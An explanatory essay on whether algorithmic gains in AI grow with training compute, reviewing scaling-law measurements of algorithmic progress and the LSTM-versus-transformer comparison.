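# Algorithmic advances whose gains grow with compute, and whether AI progress can be divided between compute and ideas

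## What does it mean for an idea's benefit to grow with compute?

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal values, called parameters. They returned to the centre of AI research around 2012, the year of the image classifier AlexNet, and researchers still disagree about why. Some credit faster hardware. The computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote in a 2019 essay that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, quotes this line to support its focus on computing power. Others credit better methods. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for recognising handwritten digits and used modern training techniques to cut its error rate by 60% without changing its size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues,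 2024) cites his result as a sign of how much those techniques have mattered.

Sutton and Karpathy contradict each other less than it seems. Sutton praised "general methods that leverage computation", but such a method is itself an idea, and its value depends on how much computation is available. Karpathy's experiment measured the value of modern techniques at one very small network size, so it doesn't show how much they would add to a large network. If an idea's value changes with the amount of computation, nobody can say how much the idea contributed without specifying that amount.

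Most of the careful measurement concerns language models, which learn to predict text, and the vocabulary comes from there too.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ho and colleagues use a common approximation, which multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

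Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 3 means, roughly, that the model typically gave the right token a 5% chance.

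No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "she ordered a", for example. The loss that no model can remove is called the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interprets it as the entropy of the data, a measure of inherent unpredictability, and the rest, the reducible loss, as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes the same split and derives that a successfully trained model's loss converges to the entropy, which depends only on the data. The irreducible loss is therefore the same for an old architecture and a new one.

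The height of that floor is hard to estimate. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language from the largest models of 2020. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) sets it at 1.9 for the web text used in the paper, and lists other groups' fits, on similar but not identical text, that range from 1.68 to 2.01.

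A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of compute, model size or data. For compute, the usual form is a power law on top of the irreducible loss:

reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The formula describes the best result at each budget, so it applies only when the allocation is compute-optimal, meaning that the budget is split between model size and training data in the way that gives the lowest loss.

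A small difference in the exponent greatly changes how much compute an improvement takes. Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images of different sizes and found an exponent of about 0.19 for 8 by 8 pixels and about 0.10 for 32 by 32. Halving the reducible loss takes about 38 times as much compute with the first exponent and about 1,000 times as much with the second.

That comparison changed the data and kept the architecture the same. The dispute over compute and ideas needs a comparison that keeps the data the same and changes the architecture, and the two architectures that matter most for it are the LSTM and the transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward, so a passage of n tokens takes n sequential steps. LSTMs led language modelling until the transformer arrived in 2017.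 A transformer relates all positions in a text to one another in parallel. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the number of sequential steps then no longer grows with the length of the text, but the work of comparing every token with every other grows with the square of that length. They argue that this overhead makes the transformer a poor choice for small training runs and a good one for large runs.

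### The gain as a function of compute

How much a new method is worth if it lowers the loss by 0.1 depends on how hard it would have been to get the same reduction by other means. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring improvements in terms of compute. They take a model trained with the improvement using compute C, and estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to perform as well. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, so if the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

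Davidson and colleagues meant their measure for improvements that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it also works for architectures and training methods. They calculated one number for each improvement, at the scale of the original experiment, and cautioned that the benefit might vary with scale. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step typically helps bigger models more.

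Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function, f(C), defined so that the old method with compute C reaches the same loss as the new method with compute C/f(C). The old method is called the reference algorithm, and a gain is always measured between two methods. If the old method stops improving at some loss, f(C) is undefined for any lower loss, because no amount of compute would let the old method reach it.

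Suppose now that both methods follow power laws, the old one with constant A and exponent a, the new one with constant B and exponent b. Setting the two reducible losses equal and solving for the new method's compute gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the two methods' exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every level of compute. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows as a power of C.

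On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and reducible loss on the vertical, both on logarithmic scales (each equal step multiplies by ten), a power law is a straight line sloping downwards. The exponent is the line's steepness. The gain from a new method is the horizontal distance between its line and the old method's, so it is constant if the lines are parallel and grows with compute if they spread apart towards the right.

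Suppose the old method has a reducible loss of 1.50 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and a scaling exponent of 0.10, so its reducible loss falls to 0.38 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that one new method has the same exponent but a lower loss at every level of compute, and another has an exponent of 0.12.

| | Old method at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Old method at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss to match | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| Compute needed by the parallel method | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
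| Gain of the parallel method | 4 | 4 |
| Compute needed by the steeper method | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Gain of the steeper method | 4 | 40 |

A laboratory that compared the two methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would judge them equally good. With a million times more compute, the factor by which the steeper method reduces compute needs rises from 4 to 40, without any further invention.

Gundlach and colleagues call an advance scale-invariant if its gain is the same at every amount of compute, and scale-dependent if the gain changes. Sanderson and colleagues use "compute-independent" and "compute-dependent" for nearly the same contrast. An advance is scale-dependent whenever the gap between the old and new methods changes with compute, even if the methods don't plot as two straight lines with different slopes. For example, correcting the balance between model size and training data produced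 a gap that follows a bent curve. A scale-dependent advance can also be worse than the old method at some amounts of compute. If the steeper line in the example is extended to the left, it meets the old one at about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and below that point the new method is worse. Sanderson and colleagues allow for this in their definition, and they add that there is usually no threshold at which the benefit switches on.

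Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated baseline, so it expresses a new model's budget as the amount of compute the old method would need to match it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the parallel method has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴. With the steeper method, the gain depends on which method's compute is fixed. The table's figure of 40 applies when the *old* method has 10²⁴ FLOP. If the *new* method has 10²⁴ FLOP, the old one would need about 8.4 × 10²⁵ to match it, which is a gain of 84. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's compute, while Gundlach and colleagues fix the old one's. This choice can roughly double the measured gain of a scale-dependent advance, as it does here, but it makes no difference for a scale-invariant one.

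Effective compute is convenient because it treats an algorithmic gain as a simple multiplier that is the same for everyone. The GATE model does this, and its developers acknowledge that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses variation across scales of computation. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI illustrates progress both as a parallel shift and as a change in slope, and calls the parallel version oversimplified.

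For some years, good evidence supported the parallel picture. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on increasing shares of the available data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Error fell as a power law in all four, and better architectures and optimizers lowered the line without making it steeper. But they measured error against the amount of training data, not compute, and their translation system was built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Ho and colleagues later gave reasons to expect lines with different slopes, including that recurrent networks and transformers seem to scale differently, though their preferred statistical model keeps the exponents fixed.

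A limitation of the compute-equivalent gain is that it counts operations, not hours or dollars. A transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once, so it makes fuller use of chips that do many calculations in parallel, and a training run can finish sooner. That speedup does not affect f(C). An idea can therefore succeed in good part because it suits the available hardware and still show a modest gain in FLOP.

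### Raising the value of ideas, and finding them

In the cases discussed so far, compute makes an existing idea more valuable. Compute can also help people find new ideas. Barnett (2025) points out in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that researchers must run experiments to develop and validate innovations, and that experiments use compute. People often conflate these two dependences on compute when they argue about hardware and ideas, although either can hold without the other.

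The transformer came out of fairly small training runs, though its advantage may be greatest in very large ones. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight graphics processors. This leaves out failed and unpublished attempts, so the true total was higher. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, some 300 times Barnett's estimate, as the compute used in a single notable training run in 2023. In Sanderson and colleagues' definition, "compute-dependent" describes the scale at which an advance yields its main benefit, and researchers may well have discovered it at a smaller scale.

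Conversely, a change to the training recipe that saves 3% at every scale is scale-invariant, but a researcher might need dozens of repeated runs to distinguish the saving from chance.

Growing compute may make a scale-dependent idea both more valuable and easier to notice. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the hypothetical example of a method that is worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵. At the smaller scale, a carefully tuned version of the old method might hide the improvement, but at the larger scale even a clumsy implementation of the new one would win. The essay also argues that if nobody had found the transformer by 2026, a badly built first attempt using that year's compute would still have beaten an LSTM by a wide margin. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute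 could keep developers from discovering such gains as well as from using them.

The two dependences imply different outcomes if compute had stopped growing in some past year. If compute only raises the value of ideas, researchers would still have found the same ones, but the scale-dependent ones would have stayed at their small early gains. If compute also helps researchers find ideas, some would not have appeared at all, including scale-invariant ones that would have been just as useful on the old machines. Experimenters can test the first possibility today by training old and new methods at several compute budgets and checking whether the new methods' advantage grows with the budget. These experiments can't show which ideas researchers would have missed, which requires evidence about how researchers worked and how much compute their experiments needed.

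## How is algorithmic progress measured, and how can growing compute enter the measurement?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress either by training old and new systems to the same score and comparing the compute each needed, or by fitting a formula to published results. Retraining measures the difference directly, but only for a handful of systems. Fitted formulas cover hundreds of models and underlie most of the widely quoted rates of progress, but they make it easy to mistake the effects of growing compute for better algorithms.

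### Retraining image classifiers to a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They retrained the networks from public code, mostly with the suggested settings, and counted the operations each used until it first reached that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and each pass took half as many operations. The compute requirement thus halved about every 16 months over those seven years. Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer hardware, gave a factor of 11 over the same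 period.

The figure of 44 is somewhat sensitive to training choices. Hernandez and Brown often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4 by changing how quickly the size of the training updates shrinks during a run, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30.

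Growing compute can't inflate this number, because every later run in the comparison is smaller than AlexNet's. For the same reason, the comparison misses any extra benefit that the newer designs have in large runs. Problems arise when someone applies such a number at another scale. Hernandez and Brown also estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. That is the 300,000-fold growth in those experiments' actual compute times 25, the gain they measured for ShuffleNet v2, a small network from 2018. Multiplying the two is valid only if the gain is the same at every scale.

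### Fitting a trend to published models

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead worked from published results. They fitted a statistical model based on scaling laws and found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every nine months, according to Ho and colleagues, who later adapted the approach. Most of the progress came from using compute, rather than data, more efficiently.

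For language models, Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. Some 231 came with enough information to use. All had a reported score on one of three standard bodies of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. To this collection, which runs from 2012 to 2023, they fitted the formula

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

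Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the number of years since a reference date. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second the error from limited data. Both shrink over time, even if N and D stay the same.

In this formula, one more year has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(α_year/α) and D by e^(β_year/β). Since compute is proportional to N times D, the yearly gain in effective compute is the product of these two factors. The central estimates are about 1.06 for parameters and 2.46 for data, or 2.6 together. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total, because neither yearly rate alone differs significantly from zero.

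Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that a model in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less compute to match the performance of one from 2014. Ho and colleagues are wary of this total. They don't observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data.

Only the date represents software quality in the formula. An LSTM and a transformer published in the same month get the same quality, whatever laboratory they came from, and the yearly multiplier is the same for tiny models and huge ones. The date term also captures anything else that improved over the years, such as training data. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, developers added Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data while keeping the total amount fixed. The model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on a Wikipedia test fell from 8.27 to 5.59. A formula with only N, D and the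 date would count this improvement as algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, including some in which the scaling exponents change over time. The version with fixed exponents predicted held-out models only slightly better than the alternatives, so the data are consistent with the assumption of scale-invariant progress but provide little evidence for it.

### What a single switch does to the measured rate

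Suppose that in some year every laboratory switches to a new architecture, and that its compute-equivalent gain over the old one is proportional to C^0.3, where C is the compute of the new model's training run. Nobody improves anything afterwards. The largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, which is roughly the pace that Ho and colleagues report for the deep learning era. The gain then grows each year by a factor of

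4^0.3 ≈ 1.5

After seven years the gain is 18 times what it was at the switch. Someone who compares each year's largest model with the old architecture will measure algorithmic progress of about 50% a year, although nobody has had a new idea since the first year. The gain is real, but it would stop growing if compute did.

An exponent of 0.3 would account for about two fifths of the rate in Ho and colleagues' study, on a logarithmic scale. For a single switch to account for the whole rate as compute grows, its gain would have to be proportional to about C^0.7.

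A fitted formula may produce the same illusion, even though it doesn't compare each model with the old architecture directly. If the old architecture has a scaling exponent of 0.10 and the new one 0.13, the gain is the C^0.3 above. With compute growing fourfold a year, the new architecture's reducible loss falls by about 16.5% a year. An analyst who sees only the results must divide that fall between compute and the date. If the analyst uses an exponent k for compute, the yearly gain attributed to algorithms is a factor of 4^(0.13/k − 1).

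| Exponent used for compute | Yearly gain credited to algorithms |
|---|---|
| 0.13 (the new architecture's) | 1.0 (no progress) |
| 0.10 (the old architecture's) | 1.5 |
| 0.065 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 9.2 |

If every model lies exactly on the compute trend, all four rows fit the results equally well. The analyst can identify the right row only from models off the trend, such as small models published late. In this example, a small model from the seventh year would be no better than an equally small one from the first year, and a regression with enough such models would correctly estimate zero progress after the switch.

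The illusion therefore doesn't always occur, but it is likely when date and compute rise together, or when the data mix both architectures and the formula allows only one exponent. A single exponent can't fit both architectures, so part of the mismatch ends up in the date term. The jump when the architecture switches also ends up there, spread over the whole period as if it had been steady progress.

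Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this argument against the 8-month halving time. In his example, the transformer is N times more efficient than the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times more efficient at the scale of 2025, with no other change. He argues that Epoch AI's method would measure an extra tenfold improvement. He puts this at 50% a year, though tenfold over seven years is closer to 39%. Byrnes concludes that the halving time is mostly an artefact. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the later correction to the balance of model size and data, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018.

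Byrnes says he wrote the piece quickly and is no expert on the subject. His example shows what happens when someone compares each new model with an LSTM. The same effect could occur in a regression on many models, and its size would depend on how closely date and compute are correlated in the data.

In the February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay, Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, concedes most of Byrnes's point without mentioning him. He writes that many gains researchers had attributed to a steady stream of new algorithms could have come from scaling up a few scale-dependent ones. Statistical models like his own tend to rule this out by assumption, and simpler trend lines have too little data to detect it. Epoch AI had already warned in its summary of the original study that an innovation's benefit depends on the model's scale.

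Ho does not conclude that scale dependence explains everything. The main experimental evidence comes from one study, by Gundlach and colleagues, which uses small training runs as proxies for much larger ones. He also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. A switch made years earlier can't explain that improvement, because its gain grows only when compute does. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

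### Why the historical data cannot decide

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so the two contributions are hard to separate. Models from before 2017 are scarce, and early researchers are unlikely to have trained language models with very large amounts of compute. A 2014 LSTM trained at 2023 scale would show directly how much algorithms had improved at that scale, but nobody trained one.

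Ho and colleagues also fitted the formula to models other than transformers. If recurrent networks had improved just as fast, the switch to transformers could hardly be the main cause of the progress. The central estimate was a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full data. But the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the result is compatible with no progress.

They also tested whether the rate changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. The halving time was much shorter after the start of 2017 than before, and no other year showed such a clear break. The transformer appeared in 2017, and a single large switch to it would produce roughly this pattern. But the data are thinnest before 2017, and the authors do not take the result as strong evidence of a speedup.

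Ho and colleagues also added a factor for transformers to the formula and obtained a compute-equivalent gain of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. The similarity of these values is not evidence against scale dependence. The factor lowers a transformer's loss by a fixed proportion and leaves its scaling exponents the same as those of other models, so the calculation could not have found a gain that grows steeply with compute.

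### Differences between laboratories

The date-only assumption causes a second problem, unrelated to scale-dependent advances. Laboratories' methods differ in quality within the same year, and laboratories choose the size of their training runs partly based on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that if laboratories with better methods also use more data, a regression attributes part of their advantage to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, perhaps because they can lead the market without more, the regression overstates progress.

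Whitfill considers both plausible, but he sees a hint in the scaling exponents that progress is overstated. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data give a data exponent, β, of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. They calculate the exponential rate of progress in the use of data as β_year divided by β, so if their β is nine times too small, that rate is about nine times too high. If the same error applied to the whole 8-month halving time, the true halving time would be about six years.

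Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and his own proof shows that it doesn't work as stated. Write g for the true yearly rate of progress, ĝ for the measured one, s for the yearly growth of datasets (all three as natural logarithms), and λ for the measured exponent divided by the true one. His equations then combine to

g = λ × ĝ − (1 − λ) × s

The last term arises because datasets grow over time. When the regression underestimates the exponent on data, it attributes part of the improvement from growing datasets to the date. The simple correction by a factor of nine keeps only the first term, so it is right only if s is zero and datasets have no trend, whereas Whitfill's theorem assumes that datasets grow.

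Restoring the missing term makes the correction implausibly large. The two exponents give a λ of about 0.11, and Ho and colleagues' central estimates give a ĝ of about 0.9. With these values, the true rate of progress is negative if datasets grow by more than about 12% a year. Whitfill's simulations, which use the real dataset sizes and dates, imply growth of roughly 2.6-fold a year. Selection could therefore explain the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04 only if language-model algorithms had become much worse every year.

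Something else must therefore explain much of the gap. The two exponents may describe different quantities. The experimental exponent applies to an error term added to an irreducible loss, whereas Ho and colleagues' preferred formula has no irreducible loss. If data-related error makes up a tenth of the total loss, an exponent of 0.37 on that tenth looks like 0.037 on the whole. Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible loss to the formula barely changed their exponents. But the fitted irreducible loss was about zero, which is not credible for natural text, so this result is only weak evidence against the explanation.

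Even a more modest selection effect can distort the measured rate substantially. With datasets growing 2.6-fold a year, an exponent that is a quarter too low makes the measured rate about twice the true one. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year is measured as 93% when better laboratories tend to use less data (a correlation of −0.5), and as 16.5% when they tend to use more (a correlation of 0.5). These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume. An error of about a factor of two in either direction seems possible, but the factor of nine has no good support.

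### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks, in place of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the value of additional compute and b represents the quality of algorithms and data. To keep date and compute apart, they estimated k within families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with one recipe. That deals directly with the problem in the table above, but only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama.

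The average k implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year. Using each family's own k instead gives factors of 4, 5 and 20, with the fastest progress for the family with the lowest k. Estimating k from all models at once gives a factor of 2.7, while a regression that estimates the effects of compute and date together gives 20. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about how much of the improvement in capability is due to compute.

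An appendix to the paper covers the case where progress changes k as well as b. The gains would then depend on scale, and there would be no single rate of algorithmic progress to report. Testing this would require frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute, and the authors did not have enough of them. They report their results assuming that the rate is the same at every scale.

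The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. For each level of capability, the author drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gives about 60, with weights the author chose by judgement.

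The one-switch argument is weak here. If developers had only moved along a fixed curve by doing larger training runs, no later model could match an earlier one with less compute. But growing compute can still enter the measurement through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The usual accounting leaves out the larger model's compute. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. As the largest models improve with scale, small models trained on their outputs can improve too, and so appear to have become more efficient.

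How much distillation contributes is unclear. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate, and including them lowered the rate slightly, from 6× to about 5× a year. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models may have remained in the main data.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this counts the same compute twice. For example, a company might get 60% of the theoretical maximum out of its chips, then drop to 40% when it buys more chips and connecting them causes delays. If its engineers restore the figure to 60%, the company could call the recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. If it also counts all the new chips as added compute, it has counted part of the growth twice. Byrnes offers this as a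 guess about what Amodei meant, and says that Amodei knows far more about training these models than he does.

Expressed as yearly factors, the main estimates compare as follows.

| Work | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published image classifiers | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
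| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6 |
| MIRI | Least compute for capabilities already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The last column doesn't establish that progress accelerated, because the benchmark studies include some improvements that developers make after the main training, which the 2024 study excludes. Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates apparent progress when the skill doesn't carry over to other work.

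In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year across all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says the number might change from one day to the next. He finds that rate hard to reconcile with how the models are built. It implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, yet both are transformers with designs that aren't radically different. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent advances both play an important part in the measured gains, but he isn't sure they explain all of them.

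## Does the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grow with compute?

Nobody has trained an LSTM at modern scale, so the main evidence comes from an experiment in which Gundlach and colleagues compared small LSTMs and transformers at several compute budgets.

### The experiment

They trained three kinds of model on C4, a large collection of web text: an LSTM of the kind available before 2017, a modern transformer, and an older transformer, made by undoing four later refinements to the modern one. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million, all tiny by current standards. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

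Gundlach and colleagues trained all the models on sequences of 128 tokens. They used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its compute-optimal point. For each architecture, they also tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They tried eight rates at each of eleven model widths, in short trials with 5% of the recommended data, and fitted a formula that gives the best rate for each model size.

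They then took each architecture's lowest loss at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest.

| Architecture | Reducible loss at compute C |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |
| Older transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |

With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the modern transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so most of the improvement in the exponent came with the change from LSTM to transformer, not with later refinements to the transformer.

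### The gain at three scales

The published fits for the LSTM and the modern transformer give a compute-equivalent gain of roughly C^0.28 / 4,200, where C is the LSTM's compute budget. The values below are calculated from these fits, not measured.

| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Compute the modern transformer needs | Gain | Position relative to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 | Inside the tested range |
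| 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 | About 100 times beyond the largest LSTM run |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 | About 100,000 times beyond it |

The last column relies on an estimate of the compute used in the largest LSTM run. With 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, the run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual approximation. The LSTM's fit therefore covers only about a tenfold range of compute, over which the gain rises from 7 to 14. The gains above that range depend on both lines staying straight.

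Even one of the paper's headline comparisons seems to need some extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and of 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. By their fit, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach 2.5. (The published fits give gains of 6.8 and 25 at these two losses, probably because the exponents are rounded.)

The gains are much larger if the transformer's compute budget is fixed instead of the LSTM's. An LSTM would need 15 times as much compute to match a modern transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, 220 times as much at 10¹⁹, and about 3,200 times as much at 10²². At 10²², the LSTM run would take more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 300 million times as much as any run in the experiment.

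The paper defines the gain with the old method's budget fixed, but some of its numbers fit only the other convention, which fixes the new method's budget. It puts the gain at 2017 compute levels at about 77. Its trend for notable models, in which compute grows 4.1 times a year and reaches 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in 2023, implies about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2017. The fits give gains of 34 for the modern transformer and 29 for the older one if an LSTM has that budget, and 135 and 87 if the transformer has it. The figure of 87 is the closest to 77, and it comes from the older transformer, which is the natural comparison for 2017.

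Gundlach and colleagues call a factor of 77 slightly larger than earlier estimates. Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is compatible with the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the other estimate, a factor of 60, to Ho and colleagues. It provides less support than it seems to, because Ho and colleagues' own formula gave only about 7.

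### How fragile the extrapolation is

The power laws fit the measured points closely, and the reported uncertainty in each exponent is at most 0.001. That is probably too low, since many neighbouring points on the curve come from the same training run and aren't independent. Gundlach and colleagues expect more uncertainty from the tuning, the irreducible loss and the choice of data than from the fitting.

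They tested making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. This raised their estimate of the efficiency gain at 2023 budgets about elevenfold or lowered it about sevenfold. The same change puts the table's figure of 340 anywhere from 130 to 890.

When the paper was revised, the estimated gain near the data hardly changed, but the extrapolated gain fell by more than half. The Epoch AI essay, which used an earlier version, reported a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and noted that a naive extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP would give a gain of more than 20,000-fold. With the transformer's budget fixed, the current fits give about 23-fold and 8,000-fold. Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and says a shortage of compute seems to have kept the experiments small.

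### Why the gap might widen

An LSTM must compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly. This difference should matter little when a prediction depends on the last few words, and more when it depends on something much earlier.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. Compared with transformers of equal size, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well but did worse on later tokens, where more context was available.

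Two of their other results suggest why this disadvantage would grow with compute. Transformers learn short-range patterns before long-range ones during training, and larger transformers gain more from additional context. A small, briefly trained transformer therefore gets most of its performance from patterns that an LSTM can also learn. As compute grows, more of the remaining improvement has to come from distant context, which LSTMs use poorly.

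This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. Kaplan and colleagues compared the architectures by number of parameters, not by training compute, and didn't report a compute exponent for the LSTM.

### Evidence from speech

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, made the same comparison for audio. At Amazon, they trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of audio, using 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands and queries. The scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the higher exponent implies that transformers would eventually overtake them.

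By the formula for the gain, these exponents make the transformer's gain proportional to about C^0.15 in speech, compared with C^0.28 in the language experiment. A thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 3 in speech and 7 in text. If the gain in text started at 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, it would reach about 60 at 10²² if it grew at the speech rate, compared with 340 at the text rate.

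In the language experiment, Gundlach and colleagues subtract the same irreducible loss from both architectures. The speech study also supports this assumption, since Droppo and Elibol found that one value, 0.306, worked for both of their architectures. When Gundlach and colleagues tried irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2, the exponents changed relatively little.

Droppo and Elibol give no error bars for their two exponents. They also describe a single learning-rate schedule for all models, so their LSTMs may not have performed as well as they could have. However, their larger LSTMs had more layers, while the LSTMs in the language experiment always had one. The two studies have partly different weaknesses and agree on the direction of the effect.

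### Studies that found equal exponents

Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, another recurrent design, on word prediction. Their scaling exponents were almost exactly the same, about 0.066, although the designs differ considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also cite *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022), a study of machine translation, as reporting that exponents change little across architectures.

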